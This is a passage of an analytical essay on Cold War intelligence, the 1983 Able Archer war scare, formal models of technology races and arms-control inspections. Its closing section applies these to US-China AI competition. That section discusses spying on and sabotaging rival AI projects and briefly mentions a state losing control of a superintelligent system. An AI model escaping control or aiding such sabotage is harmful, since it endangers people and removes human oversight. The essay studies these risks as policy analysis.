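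### The pressure on Moscow

From early in Reagan's first term, American warships sailed close to Soviet waters and launched aircraft that flew towards Soviet airspace and turned back at the last minute. These operations were meant to make the Soviet Union feel vulnerable, whereas Eisenhower had wanted his overflights of the country to go unnoticed. According to an official National Security Agency history, Reagan's operations "were calculated to induce paranoia, and they did".

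In April and May 1983, three American carrier groups with 40 ships held an exercise in the Pacific, and Navy aircraft made a mock bombing run over a Soviet military site on the island of Zeleny. When Moscow protested, Pentagon planners acknowledged internally that the aircraft "probably did pass over" the islands. The State Department rejected the protest anyway, because the United States did not regard the island as Soviet territory. Andropov ordered his forces to shoot down any aircraft that crossed the border again.

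On 1 September Soviet air defences shot down a South Korean airliner that had strayed off course, killing everyone on board. The agency's historian had no doubt that Soviet controllers thought they were tracking an American spy plane. One had been flying nearby on a parallel route, waiting to observe a Soviet missile test. The historian also thought that after the incursion in April, letting another aircraft through without acting was "unthinkable". The controllers failed to identify their target and Moscow then lied about what had happened, but American reconnaissance and probing also contributed to the disaster.

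Soviet leaders worried more about the Pershing II, a ballistic missile that NATO was due to deploy in West Germany at the end of November. Andropov told a West German politician, Hans-Jochen Vogel, that it could reach Soviet territory in about six minutes, compared with 30 for a missile from America. Washington announced a range of 1,800 kilometres, too short to reach Moscow. Soviet specialists put it at 2,500 kilometres, enough to hit Moscow and kill the leadership before anyone could order a response. The Soviet Union had partly provoked the NATO deployment by deploying its own SS-20 missiles against Western Europe.

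Andropov feared accidental war as well as a deliberate attack. He warned Vogel that "a drunken American sergeant or a drug addict" might be at the nuclear button. Simon Miles, an American historian who doubts that there was a crisis in November 1983, thinks Soviet leaders feared accidental war most. RYAN would have been of little use against that, because it looked for preparations, such as stockpiling blood, that would not come before an accident.

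### Able Archer and the Soviet alert

Able Archer was an annual exercise in which headquarters staff practised the messages and consultations NATO would use to release its nuclear weapons. No combat troops moved. The exercise came at the end of Autumn Forge, a much larger series of manoeuvres with conventional forces.

The 1983 version was more realistic than earlier ones. NATO tested new message formats and procedures. In previous years its forces had started the exercise on general alert, but this time they simulated moving up to it in stages from normal readiness. Some aircraft taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads. In the weeks before, 170 flights had brought 19,000 American soldiers to Europe under radio silence.

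The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the exercise reprints the 1990 board's findings on the Soviet reaction. The Soviet Union flew more than 36 intelligence missions, significantly more than in previous years. It put parts of at least two air armies on alert, moved nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage to the units that would use them, and brought some forces to 30 minutes' readiness around the clock. It suspended all flights except intelligence missions from 4 to 10 November, probably to have as many aircraft as possible ready for combat, and the alert was over by 11 November.

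The dates matter for judging RYAN's part in this. Soviet fighter-bombers in East Germany went on alert on the evening of 2 November. A British report dated the exercise 2 to 11 November, but the National Security Archive's *Able Archer 83 Less Frightening than Many Have Claimed* (2017) cites an American after-action report showing that it began on 7 November. The earlier date probably came from the exercise's fictional backstory. The alert therefore cannot have been a response to nuclear messages that Soviet listeners heard during the exercise.

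The alert of Soviet aircraft was probably not a response to RYAN reports on the exercise either. According to Gordievsky, Moscow sent its stations an urgent telegram on 8 or 9 November about an alert at American bases. By then the aircraft had been on alert for six days, and the KGB was still asking its officers what was going on. Gordievsky knew nothing of the Soviet military alert.

A more likely explanation is that Soviet commanders expected an exercise some time between 3 and 11 November and took precautions in advance. In Warsaw Pact exercise scenarios, a NATO attack had long started from a large training manoeuvre. That year, in its own exercise, Zapad-83, the Soviet Union had rehearsed striking first if it received reliable news that the enemy had decided to attack.

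### An officer who did not know enough to worry

Leonard Perroots was the senior intelligence officer of the US Air Force in Europe. His *End of Tour Report Addendum* (Perroots, 1989) describes what he knew at the time and what he learned later. On the morning of 5 November, he read an intercept report that fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany were on heightened alert, with one squadron in each regiment armed. If the order applied everywhere, at least 108 aircraft were armed. One squadron seemed to be loading weapons it had never loaded before.

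Perroots's commander asked him whether to raise the readiness of real American forces, and Perroots advised him to wait and watch. Nearly a month later, on 2 December, the American side learned from another intercept report that the alert had also covered the Soviet 4th Air Army in Poland and had included preparations for the "immediate use of nuclear weapons". Perroots wrote that he was not sure what he would have advised if he had known this in November.

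The board called his advice "fortuitous, if ill-informed". If American aircraft had gone on alert as well, Soviet commanders would have seen what they feared. Partial knowledge may have been safer in this case, because more information about the Soviet aircraft could easily have made the situation worse unless it included the reason they were on alert.

American warning staff also missed much of what happened. Soviet pilots normally did not fly during the 7 November holiday marking the anniversary of the Revolution, so the suspension of flights looked ordinary at first. It had lasted about a week when photographs showed fully armed fighters at a base in East Germany.

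### Was there a crisis?

The 1990 board read hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 American and British officials. It concluded that the United States might have inadvertently put its relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". The National Security Archive fought for 12 years to get the review released and has defended the board's conclusion ever since.

Jones and colleagues quote the board's view that there was "little doubt" the exercise had worried the Soviets, but they leave out the rest of the sentence, which said that the depth of the concern was hard to gauge. The board also acknowledged that American intelligence had found no sign of the large-scale mobilisation it expected before a war, though the board wondered whether such signs would have been visible.

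Mark Kramer, a historian of the Soviet bloc, calls the episode a non-crisis, and Miles calls it "the war scare that wasn't". According to the Wilson Center's *Crying Wolf?*, Miles argues that the alert in East Germany and Poland began and ended before Able Archer. He is right about the start, but his end date conflicts with the board's finding that Soviet aircraft were grounded until 10 November.

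Colom Piella makes the most detailed case against RYAN's importance. He argues that in November 1983 it was still only a project, so it could not have given any warning. The files support him on how undeveloped the organisation was. Kryuchkov told the East Germans that autumn that the KGB had filled seven binders with possible warning signs but had taken no central decisions. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Project RYaN* dates one record of these talks to 7 November, the day Able Archer began. The new division was not created until July 1984, and the Stasi did not begin systematic work until 1985.

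But KGB stations had been under orders to look for signs since February 1983, and some were reporting every two weeks. Colom Piella suggests that the KGB may have wanted these reports only to develop and test its indicators. Even if that is true, the unfinished warning system may have been more dangerous than a finished one, because headquarters was already receiving alarming reports and had not yet agreed how to judge or discount them.

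He and Kramer also question the urgent telegram of 8 or 9 November. Nobody has found a copy, and Gordievsky may have misunderstood or exaggerated it. American bases had reason to tighten security because a bomb had destroyed the US Marine barracks in Beirut two weeks earlier. Rupp, the agent at NATO headquarters, said that during the exercise he received an urgent question about whether NATO was preparing to attack, but there is no evidence for that message either.

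Colom Piella goes too far when he concludes that, because RYAN was unfinished, there was no nuclear crisis. The Soviet air force did go on alert, and it didn't need the KGB's help to do so. He concedes that nobody has satisfactorily explained the air force's movements.

Soviet officials later disagreed about how close war had seemed. Sergei Akhromeyev, then deputy chief of the General Staff, did not remember Able Archer by name and felt no immediate threat of war, although he considered Autumn Forge one of NATO's most dangerous exercises. Andrian Danilevich, a military strategist, also recalled no immediate threat and thought the KGB exaggerated what it did not understand. Vitalii Kataev, an adviser on the defence industry, remembered the early 1980s as "a pre-wartime period", with officials on duty through the night.

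Viktor Yesin, who served in the missile forces, gave the account that best fits the other evidence. He said his forces went on combat alert but never came close to launching. He said they knew NATO was holding an exercise but could not completely rule out a real strike. East German intelligence took a similar view at the time. It reported on 7 November that the nuclear escalation was part of the exercise and did not reflect NATO's view of the international situation.

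This looks like a serious precaution by people who thought an attack unlikely. It was still dangerous because Andropov, probably the only person who could order the use of nuclear weapons at short notice, was gravely ill, and armed aircraft on both sides were close to a border where a mistake could have had terrible consequences. But even the National Security Archive, the leading advocate of the view that the scare was real, agrees that there is no evidence of an imminent Soviet launch.

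Some of this evidence has recently become harder to find. The National Security Archive (2025) reported on 14 November that the State Department had republished a volume of its official history without 15 pages on Able Archer. In 2024, a court had ruled that the CIA did not have to release an original copy of Perroots's memorandum, which the volume had already printed, but the court had not asked for the printed version to be removed. According to The Washington Post, this is the first known case of the department removing published documents from the series. The Archive has posted the missing pages.

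The removed State Department *Editorial Note* offers mixed evidence. It contains Perroots's warning, which supports those who think the danger was serious. But the department's historians also wrote in it that it "remains unclear" whether Soviet leaders believed the United States was planning a first strike, and that later accounts tended to confuse the exercise with the wider talk of war.

### What Gordievsky told London and Washington

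Gordievsky was deputy head of the KGB's London station. The British passed summaries of his reports to Washington but hid his identity. The National Security Archive (2013) quotes the CIA calling him the West's "sole source of information" on the war scare, although Colom Piella writes that the British also had a Czechoslovak intelligence officer as a source.

The British government at first suspected that the KGB's alarm was disinformation meant to stop the Pershing missiles, but took it more seriously after Able Archer. The National Security Archive's *British Documents Confirm UK Alerted US to Danger of Able Archer 83* (2013) describes how Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher ordered officials to "urgently consider how to approach the Americans" about Soviet fears of a surprise attack.

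The Americans were not very receptive. When the British ambassador raised the danger with Lawrence Eagleburger, a senior State Department official, the department's intelligence bureau supplied a sceptical version of events to discourage the British. Some Americans suspected that London was using the scare to make Reagan soften his language and delay the missiles. They were partly right about British motives, since the CIA's 1997 study also says Thatcher tried to use the episode to influence Reagan.

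In May 1984 American agencies wrote that they "believe strongly" that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict. They explained each unusual Soviet action separately as training, propaganda or routine. Because only selected air units had gone on alert, they concluded that Moscow could not really have expected an attack.

The 1990 board objected that the analysts had never specified what they would expect to see if the Soviets *were* afraid. The KGB made much the same mistake in RYAN, assuming that the West was planning an attack and interpreting NATO's procedures accordingly. The American analysts knew that the West was not planning one and found it hard to imagine that anyone in Moscow might sincerely believe it was.

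The dates suggest that Gordievsky had much less influence on Reagan's conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union in January 1984 than is commonly believed.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 1983 | The RYAN directive reaches the KGB's London station |
| 2 November 1983 | Soviet aircraft in East Germany go on alert |
| 7–11 November | NATO holds Able Archer |
| 18 November | Reagan writes in his diary about Soviet fears |
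| January 1984 | Reagan's conciliatory speech |
| March 1984 | British report on Able Archer |
| May 1984 | American agencies dismiss the war scare |
| June 1984 | The CIA director tells Reagan of a "stunning array of indicators" |
| July 1985 | Gordievsky escapes from Moscow to Britain |
| October 1985 | His full report on RYAN circulates in Washington |

The British report on Able Archer, the American estimate and Gordievsky's full account all came after the speech. So did the CIA memorandum that led Reagan to call the events "really scary".

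Gordievsky's earlier reports could still have had some influence. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, recalled in 1988 that he had discussed them with the president several times in 1983 and early 1984. But he denied that they had changed the policy. He said Reagan had always meant to build up American strength in his first term and return to diplomacy in his second, and that the speech was a natural step in that plan.

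McFarlane claimed that Reagan thought Soviet fears of attack were best ignored. The National Security Archive says Reagan's diary contradicts this. On 18 November 1983, a week after Able Archer ended, Reagan wrote that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that someone should tell them nobody intended to attack. The entry counts against McFarlane's claim, but it does not show where Reagan got the idea that the Soviets were afraid. The State Department's historians found no document informing him of the Soviet alert at the time. Two days before the diary entry, however, McFarlane had sent him a memorandum reporting that many recent visitors to Moscow had found people there highly anxious.

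Reagan was already discussing a private channel to Moscow with George Shultz, the secretary of state, who had been pressing for more dialogue throughout 1983. Gordievsky's warnings probably strengthened a change of tone that was coming anyway. His fuller account reached a few American officials just before Reagan first met Gorbachev in November 1985. Even then, according to the CIA, intelligence analysts "continued to scoff" at the war scare.

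### Did the fear build any weapons?

Most of what the Soviet Union did in 1983 and 1984 affected how quickly it could fight, which matters for crisis stability, but did not enlarge its arsenal. It called up more reservists, put aircraft on alert, and in 1984 kept back the army trucks that normally helped with the harvest.

The 1990 review does contain some evidence of extra arms production. The Soviet Union increased its purchases of military equipment by 5 to 10% in 1983, at the expense of civilian goods, and converted tractor plants to make tanks. Able Archer, held in November, cannot explain an increase that must have begun well before then. RYAN might have contributed to it, but so might the Pershing missiles, Reagan's military build-up and his plan for missile defence, all of which Moscow could read about in the newspapers. The increase also has to be reconciled with Garthoff's finding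 that Soviet military spending grew slowly until the middle of the decade.

Kremlin politics may have mattered more than anything the KGB's agents reported. In the reply to Perroots that the State Department later removed, two American intelligence officials suggested that Andropov had promised the armed forces more money in return for backing his bid for the leadership. A frightening picture of the West would have helped him keep their support. If so, RYAN resembled the bomber and missile gaps, when alarming intelligence suited people who already wanted the weapons.

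Andropov also told Vogel that if NATO deployed its new missiles, the Soviet Union would station more of its own against West Germany. He was reacting to weapons NATO had announced in 1979, so the Soviet Union did not need spies to learn of them. NATO began deploying them on schedule in late November 1983, despite the war scare, which many in Washington took for propaganda.

Schaefer thinks it "does not seem far-fetched" that RYAN increased Soviet anxieties and that these anxieties later encouraged Gorbachev to seek disarmament. That is possible, although Gorbachev also had a failing economy to worry about. In 1987 he and Reagan agreed to destroy the Pershing II and SS-20 missiles. In September of that year, the KGB included NATO's plans to eliminate missiles in its monthly report on signs of a surprise nuclear attack.

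## What do models, experiments and dispute data say about knowing a rival's strength?

The Cold War happened only once, so it cannot show how often better knowledge of a rival calms an arms race and how often it makes one worse. Economists and political scientists have looked for more general answers in mathematical models, an experiment and statistics on armed disputes. The models suggest the effect of better knowledge depends partly on how close the rivals are. But nearly all of this work assumes that what the rivals know about each other is true.

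### Racing to build something dangerous

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states racing to build a powerful military technology that could cause a disaster for both. Each state has a capability, which reflects factors such as its wealth and military budget, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a state down, so its performance in the race is its capability minus its safety. The winner's safety level is the chance that it uses the technology successfully, so a level of 0.75 leaves a 25% chance of disaster. Losing the race is usually better than a disaster, but bitter enemies may see little difference.

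The model compares three conditions: neither state knows either side's capability, each knows only its own, or each knows both. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention that the third condition could arise, for example, from espionage so good that nobody can keep a secret.

A state that knows only its own capability can tell whether it is strong or weak by general standards. Strong states can be careful, while weak ones gamble. Once states know both capabilities, their behavior depends on the gap between them. If the gap is large, the leader can be careful and the other state has little to gain from gambling, but when it is small, both cut safety to get ahead.

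An earlier model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, which they wrote about teams racing to build the first powerful AI, is easier to calculate because the best performer always wins. Take two teams so hostile that each thinks the other's success would be as bad as a disaster. If each knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of

its own capability ÷ 2.

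If both know both capabilities, the leader's safety is

its own capability − its rival's capability.

Safety cannot exceed 1 in either case. The table shows what happens to a leader with a capability of 1.5.

| Rival's capability | Risk of disaster if each knows only its own | Risk of disaster if both know both |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 25% | 80% |
| 0.4 | 25% | 0% |

A leader that knows only its own capability chooses a safety level of 0.75 against either rival, because it cannot tell them apart. If it learns that its rival is at 1.3, it expects that rival to drop every precaution rather than lose, so it must cut its own safety to 0.2 to stay level. If it learns that its rival is at 0.4, it can be completely safe, because that rival could not catch up even by dropping every precaution.

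Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when capabilities are spread evenly between zero and some maximum. If the maximum is 2, their formulas for these two hostile teams give a 33% risk when each team knows only its own capability and 42% when each knows both capabilities. If the maximum is 4, the risks are 8% and 23%. When neither team knows either capability, the risk is zero in both cases, because a team that doesn't know where it stands cannot tell whether cutting corners would help.

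"Racing to the Precipice", a model of teams competing to build AI, concludes that information increases the danger, but its formulas include exceptions. If two teams have capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, and each thinks the other's success would be only half as bad as a disaster, the risk of disaster is 56% when each team knows only its own capability. It falls to 42% when both capabilities are known.

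Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to the model, so that the better performer does not always win. Its chance of winning is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−m × lead)),

where e is about 2.718 and m, which they call decisiveness, measures how much a lead counts. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning if m is 1 and 88% if m is 10. In their main example, with very hostile rivals, knowing both capabilities is safer than knowing only one's own as long as m is below about 6. Above that it is more dangerous. When luck matters a lot, even close rivals gain little by cutting corners.

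They expect races to become more decisive as the science gets clearer, citing the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the British and American governments had a much clearer idea of what building a bomb would take, and the Americans sharply increased spending.

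### What the race models miss about the Cold War

Emery-Xu and colleagues give one historical case for each combination of a large or small gap with public or private knowledge. The cases illustrate the model but do not test it, and some fit badly. For example, they treat South Africa's secret nuclear programme as a case of a small gap, although South Africa was far behind the superpowers.

They use the ICBM race as their example of a large gap with private knowledge, and suggest that Moscow might have prevented a dangerous race by credibly revealing its missile numbers. The dates count against this, because most of the American build-up came after the United States learned in 1961 how few missiles Moscow had. By their own figures, the United States had 40 ICBMs then and more than 1,000 by 1965. Buying more missiles also differs from cutting safety to finish one first, which is what the model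 describes. The explosion at Tyuratam in October 1960 is closer to the kind of accident in the model, but it harmed only the Soviet side.

The space race fits better. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in full view, and the United States, which was not far behind, hurried its own programme and launched a satellite four months later. Sputnik correctly showed Americans that the Soviet Union had a powerful rocket, but it also led them to believe in a missile gap that did not exist.

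That kind of mistake cannot happen in either model. States may not know each other's capability, but they do know the range of possible values and how likely each one is. Neither model includes bluffing or an air force that inflates an estimate to win money for bombers.

The simpler formula can still show what a false estimate might do, although Armstrong and colleagues do not use it this way. Suppose the leader at 1.5 faces the rival at 0.4, but its intelligence service reports 1.3. The leader cuts its safety to 0.2, and the risk of disaster is 80%, when an accurate report would have made it zero. The leader would have done better with no report, since the risk would then have been 25%.

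The American decision to speed up the hydrogen bomb in 1950 resembles this case, because General Loper feared that the Soviet Union had caught up with the United States when it was years behind. The Manhattan Project also resembles it. Albert Einstein, who had urged Roosevelt to look into atomic weapons, said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. But better intelligence might not have been enough, because Emery-Xu and colleagues note that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war.

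Espionage also seldom produces the public knowledge in these models, where each side knows both sides' capabilities and knows that the other does too. For several weeks in 1961, Washington knew how weak the Soviet missile force was, but Khrushchev had no official confirmation that it knew. Neither model covers cases where only one side has such knowledge, or where a side does not know that its rival has discovered its strength.

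### What people do when they fall behind

The models also assume that everyone calculates perfectly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports how 338 people recruited online behaved in a simplified race. Pairs of participants played as rival companies developing a technology. Every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate payoff.

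A race lasted at least five rounds and about nine on average, but players did not know when it would end. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, and players who tied shared the prize. Anyone who won or tied could then lose everything. The risk rose the more often they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

Even in the 90% group, a player could gain by taking a small risk. In a nine-round race against someone who always chose Safe, a player who chose Unsafe once would win, but with a 10% risk of losing everything. That player could expect about 99 units, compared with 59 each if both players always chose Safe.

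Before collecting their data, the researchers predicted that players would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also predicted that players' general attitudes to risk would matter. Neither prediction held, so they looked for other patterns in the results.

The clearest result was that players responded to each other. When two players were level and one had just chosen Safe, that player's odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe.

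Players who were behind also chose Unsafe more often, which gave the paper its title, but the evidence for this is weaker. After both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter in one version of the analysis, but the effect was not statistically significant in another. The effect also seems to disappear among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival. A player could fall behind only if the rival had chosen Unsafe more often, so it is hard to tell whether players who were behind chose Unsafe because they feared losing or because they tended to copy their rival.

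Khrushchev's decision to put missiles in Cuba looks like the behaviour in the title, since he was behind in the arms race and took a dangerous shortcut. But the Soviet Union had also been behind in the late 1950s, when its leaders apparently chose to wait for a better ICBM. Eisenhower, meanwhile, halted the U-2 flights despite constant talk that the United States was falling behind.

The experiment cannot show whether these leaders would have behaved differently with better information, because its players always saw each other's moves, positions and accumulated risk and could not mislead one another. A failure also hurt only the player who had taken the risk.

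### Enough inspection, but not too much

Players in these races cannot agree to stop. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that push a technology forward until each decides to stop, at a growing risk of a disaster that would ruin both. When the risk is high enough, each firm wants to stop if the other does.

There is a limit to how far two firms will go if each sees at once when the other has stopped, but they may go on until disaster strikes if they find out too slowly. Faster detection does not always help, because when the firms only partly trust each other, it can tempt each to wait for proof that the other has stopped first.

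These firms need to know what the rival is doing, which is different from knowing how strong it is. McNamara had the first kind of knowledge in mind in 1961 when he said he would find out about a Soviet build-up in time to respond.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states make few agreements to limit weapons, even though these would save both sides money, because of what inspections can reveal. Inspectors could catch cheats, but they may also learn things that would help their own country in a war, such as where to strike.

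In their model, one state might arm secretly and the other watches it. The watched state can admit inspectors or stay closed, which leaves the other to rely on its own spies and satellites. An agreement without inspectors can work if

chance of losing the deal × value of the deal ≥ expected gain from cheating.

A cheat loses the deal if it gets caught or if its new weapons succeed and everyone sees them. Suppose that a year of cheating costs 1, has a 10% chance of success, and would bring a gain of 50 if it succeeded. The expected gain is then 0.1 × 50 − 1 = 4. If the deal is worth 10, the chance of losing it must be at least 40%. Success accounts for 10 points of that, so the other side has to catch a third of the failed attempts:

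0.1 + 0.9 × ⅓ = 0.4.

These figures are invented and don't account for any preference for earlier gains, but they show that imperfect spying can support an agreement.

If spying is not good enough to deter cheating, the two sides need inspections thorough enough to do so. But if the inspections reveal too much, the watching state may do better by attacking or demanding more, and the watched state may do better by expelling the inspectors and arming. Even when both states would be better off with a deal, it survives only if some level of inspection deters cheating without revealing too much.

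Soviet behaviour fits this quite well. According to a 1963 American government paper cited by Coe and Vaynman, Moscow objected to inspectors mainly because they might find targets for an American strike. The Soviet Union did accept inspections in Antarctica, where it had little to protect. American officials also worried about their own secrets. They sometimes proposed inspections that they would not have accepted themselves, because they were confident that Moscow would refuse.

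Coe and Vaynman are less convincing when they argue that the 1964 missile freeze failed and the 1972 agreement succeeded because spy satellites had arrived in between. Corona had already been photographing the Soviet Union for more than three years when Johnson proposed the freeze. Satellites did improve after that, and the launchers limited in 1972 were easier to count than the missiles that the freeze would have covered. But near-equality in ICBMs may have mattered as much as satellites. The Soviet Union had caught up by 1972, whereas the freeze would have left it far behind, as Coe and Vaynman acknowledge in a footnote.

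The superpowers agreed to an arms limit in 1972, when they were nearly equal and knew it. This is also a problem for the race models, because near-equality should be dangerous in a decisive race. The most successful arms agreements between the world wars had set an example by limiting battleships and other large warships, which countries could count reliably through espionage.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, the watching state can miss cheating but never sees cheating that is not there. The model therefore leaves out errors like the American suspicion that an anti-aircraft missile was meant for missile defence, or the KGB's misreading of NATO exercises. If false alarms were possible, closer monitoring could produce more of them and might destroy an agreement that both sides were keeping.

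The model also takes as given any harm a closed state suffers from spying it has not agreed to. But Corona satellites exposed Soviet silos whether or not Moscow signed an agreement.

### Do spy satellites prevent wars?

In *Spying from Space*, Early and Gartzke (2021) examined pairs of states from 1950 to 2010 to see whether reconnaissance satellites affected the likelihood of military disputes with high casualties. Such disputes were significantly less likely if either state had satellites, and the effect was especially strong if both did. In an article for the Lowy Institute, they say the result held after they allowed for military and economic power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries.

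Their explanation is that satellites make surprise attacks harder. An attacker has to assume its target can see troops gathering, so it may decide negotiation is safer. Satellites also keep working when everyone knows about them. A country that finds a spy in its computers will fix the weakness that let the spy in, but it cannot easily hide an army from a satellite.

That explanation fits the superpowers' acceptance of satellites better than their reaction to the U-2. It also fits Herman's view that American presidents were reassured by their warning system. But the superpowers had avoided open war for 15 years before Corona returned any film. Most of the first countries to acquire spy satellites also had nuclear weapons or were working on them, which is another good reason not to attack them. A statistical comparison can adjust for such differences only to the extent that they can be measured.

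Shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Early and Gartzke wrote about the build-up of Russian forces on the border in an article for Good Authority. Satellites had made the build-up impossible to hide, and Early and Gartzke thought the disadvantage of invading without surprise might make Vladimir Putin hesitate. They also warned that photographs could show what Russia was doing but not why. The invasion is a single case and cannot refute a claim about likelihoods, but it shows that an attacker may go ahead even when the world can see its preparations.

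The study also measures serious fighting rather than arsenal size, so it is more relevant to crisis stability than to arms racing. Both superpowers were operating spy satellites by 1963 and built most of their missiles and warheads after that.

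## Would spying make rivalry over AI safer?

The United States and China lead the world in AI, and no agreement lets either inspect the other's programmes. Each government has to rely on public sources, inference or espionage to learn about the other's unreleased work.

Spying could help each side rule out a very large secret programme. It would be much less help in judging how good the rival's best models are. It also carries risks that satellite photography did not, because an intruder in a developer's computers may be able to copy or damage a model.

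### What a rival can see

Developers train an AI model by running vast amounts of data through thousands of specialised chips. This produces a set of numbers called the model's weights, and anyone who copies the weights has the model.

The largest AI training runs are hard to hide. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) point out that few companies can make the necessary chips and that most of the world's AI computing power sits in large data centres. They think satellites would easily spot a big government AI project in the American desert. Burying a data centre that size could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and could cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

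The outside of a data centre gives away little about the work inside it, however.

| What a rival wants to know | What it can observe from outside | What usually stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Data centres, their power supply, chip purchases | How much of it trains new models and how much serves customers |
| Quality of the methods | Published papers, openly released models | New algorithms and training techniques |
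| The best model | Released products | Models the developer has not released |
| Purpose | Public plans and budgets | Military and other intended uses |

Even a perfect count of chips leaves a wide range of possibilities. Suppose that a company has 100,000 chips. It might use a fifth of them to train its next model, or four-fifths. Its methods might be ordinary, or they might get three times as much out of each chip. Measured in chips used with ordinary methods, the effort behind the new model is then somewhere between

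100,000 × 0.2 × 1 = 20,000

and

100,000 × 0.8 × 3 = 240,000.

These figures are invented, and their twelvefold range is much wider than the range of American forecasts in 1960. That year, the Air Force predicted that the Soviets would have three and a half times as many missiles in 1963 as the Army and Navy predicted.

Hendrycks and colleagues call computing power the most robust guide to what a model can do, and they report a correlation of more than 95% between the two. Their chart, though, covers models whose computing power differed by up to a thousandfold. A strong correlation over that range helps to tell a leading model from a minor one, but it is much less useful for comparing two rivals whose resources differ by a factor of two or three.

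### The DeepSeek surprise

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost considerably less than leading American ones and needed much less equipment. DeepSeek partly credited better algorithms. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) quotes a Cipher Brief report that senior policymakers from both the Biden and Trump administrations said the release surprised them. It also surprised many leading American developers.

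Nobody outside government can say how large the official error was, because American intelligence estimates of Chinese AI from that time are still secret. Historians therefore cannot compare forecasts with results as they have for Soviet bombers and missiles. The Cipher Brief inferred from the officials' surprise that the intelligence agencies had not warned them. That is a reasonable guess, although officials sometimes overlook a warning.

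American observers underrated DeepSeek, probably because they misjudged its engineers' ability more than its number of chips. An accurate count of the chips would not have revealed how much the engineers could do with them. Analysts in the 1970s also misjudged the quality of Soviet missiles more than the quantity, but they overrated the missiles' accuracy.

An underestimate can lead to an overestimate later. The low missile forecasts of the 1960s left the CIA open to charges of complacency, and Team B's forecasts in 1976 were much too high. People who didn't foresee DeepSeek have a similar reason to exaggerate the next Chinese advance.

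China could also misjudge the United States. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, expects China to follow American work closely, because American developers probably cannot keep its spies out. But influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's kind of model will lead to superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks). If they are wrong, they could have accurate reports from inside American companies and still not expect superintelligence.

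Mulligan (2026), a former CIA officer, warns in *Espionage in Our AI Future* that intelligence officers may not recognise valuable technical information about AI. Mulligan also thinks AI makes it easier for a dishonest source to invent convincing reports and documents. A government could end up less able to tell which reports about its rival to believe, even as it collects more of them.

### Deterrence by sabotage

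Hendrycks and colleagues propose a form of deterrence that begins with espionage. They reason that a state developing superintelligence could use it to dominate all the others, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. They expect rivals to spy on the state's AI projects and sabotage any that looked threatening enough, before either could happen. A government that expected this would have little reason to race for sole control. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which an attacker could expect its own destruction.

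In this scheme, spies would have to recognise harmless projects as well as warn of dangerous ones, so that nobody attacked a data centre that only ran an ordinary chatbot.

The case for relying on spying resembles what Herman found in the Western warning system. A government confident of discovering a dangerous project in time can wait, as McNamara could when he refused to order 2,600 Minutemen. The scheme also needs no treaty at the start, only a shared understanding that others are watching and could act, which is an advantage between rivals who distrust each other. Hendrycks and colleagues think a voluntary halt to AI development would fail because each side would suspect the other of carrying on in secret.

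They want governments to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, rather than depend on espionage alone. They compare these inspections to the flights under the Open Skies Treaty. They also suggest, while acknowledging that the idea is speculative, that an AI system might one day examine a facility and report only whether it was creating a dangerous new model. That would ease the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, in which inspections thorough enough to detect cheating reveal too much other information.

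Delaney estimates how likely such a standoff is by splitting it into steps. There is about a 70% chance that China would expect a lone American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If so, there is a 60% chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attacks, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25.

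Better intelligence would mainly affect the first of these numbers. The other two depend on how much risk each government would accept once it believed the reports.

### Would anyone notice in time?

According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, plans of this kind assume that there is a level of AI progress outsiders can detect, and that they can stop the work before it goes further. AI Frontiers doubts that rivals could do this reliably. Progress may come in bursts, and it may come from new algorithms that need no new chips. At least a dozen American companies and several in Europe work on advanced models. Chinese companies are harder for foreign spies to penetrate. Many of them do release their models openly, which lets anyone examine a finished model but gives no warning of the next one.

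Analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service and wrongly conclude that it was racing for superintelligence, or they might miss a new design altogether. Each side might also attack because it expected the other to attack first, the classic form of crisis instability.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer this and other objections in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, published in AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks edits. They agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without their scheme. They argue that the scheme would at least encourage governments to explain what would provoke them. They most want to deter the stage in which AI systems do AI research on their own, and they cite projections that this would take months to years to produce superintelligence. David Abecassis, one of the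 critics they answer, thinks it could take days to weeks.

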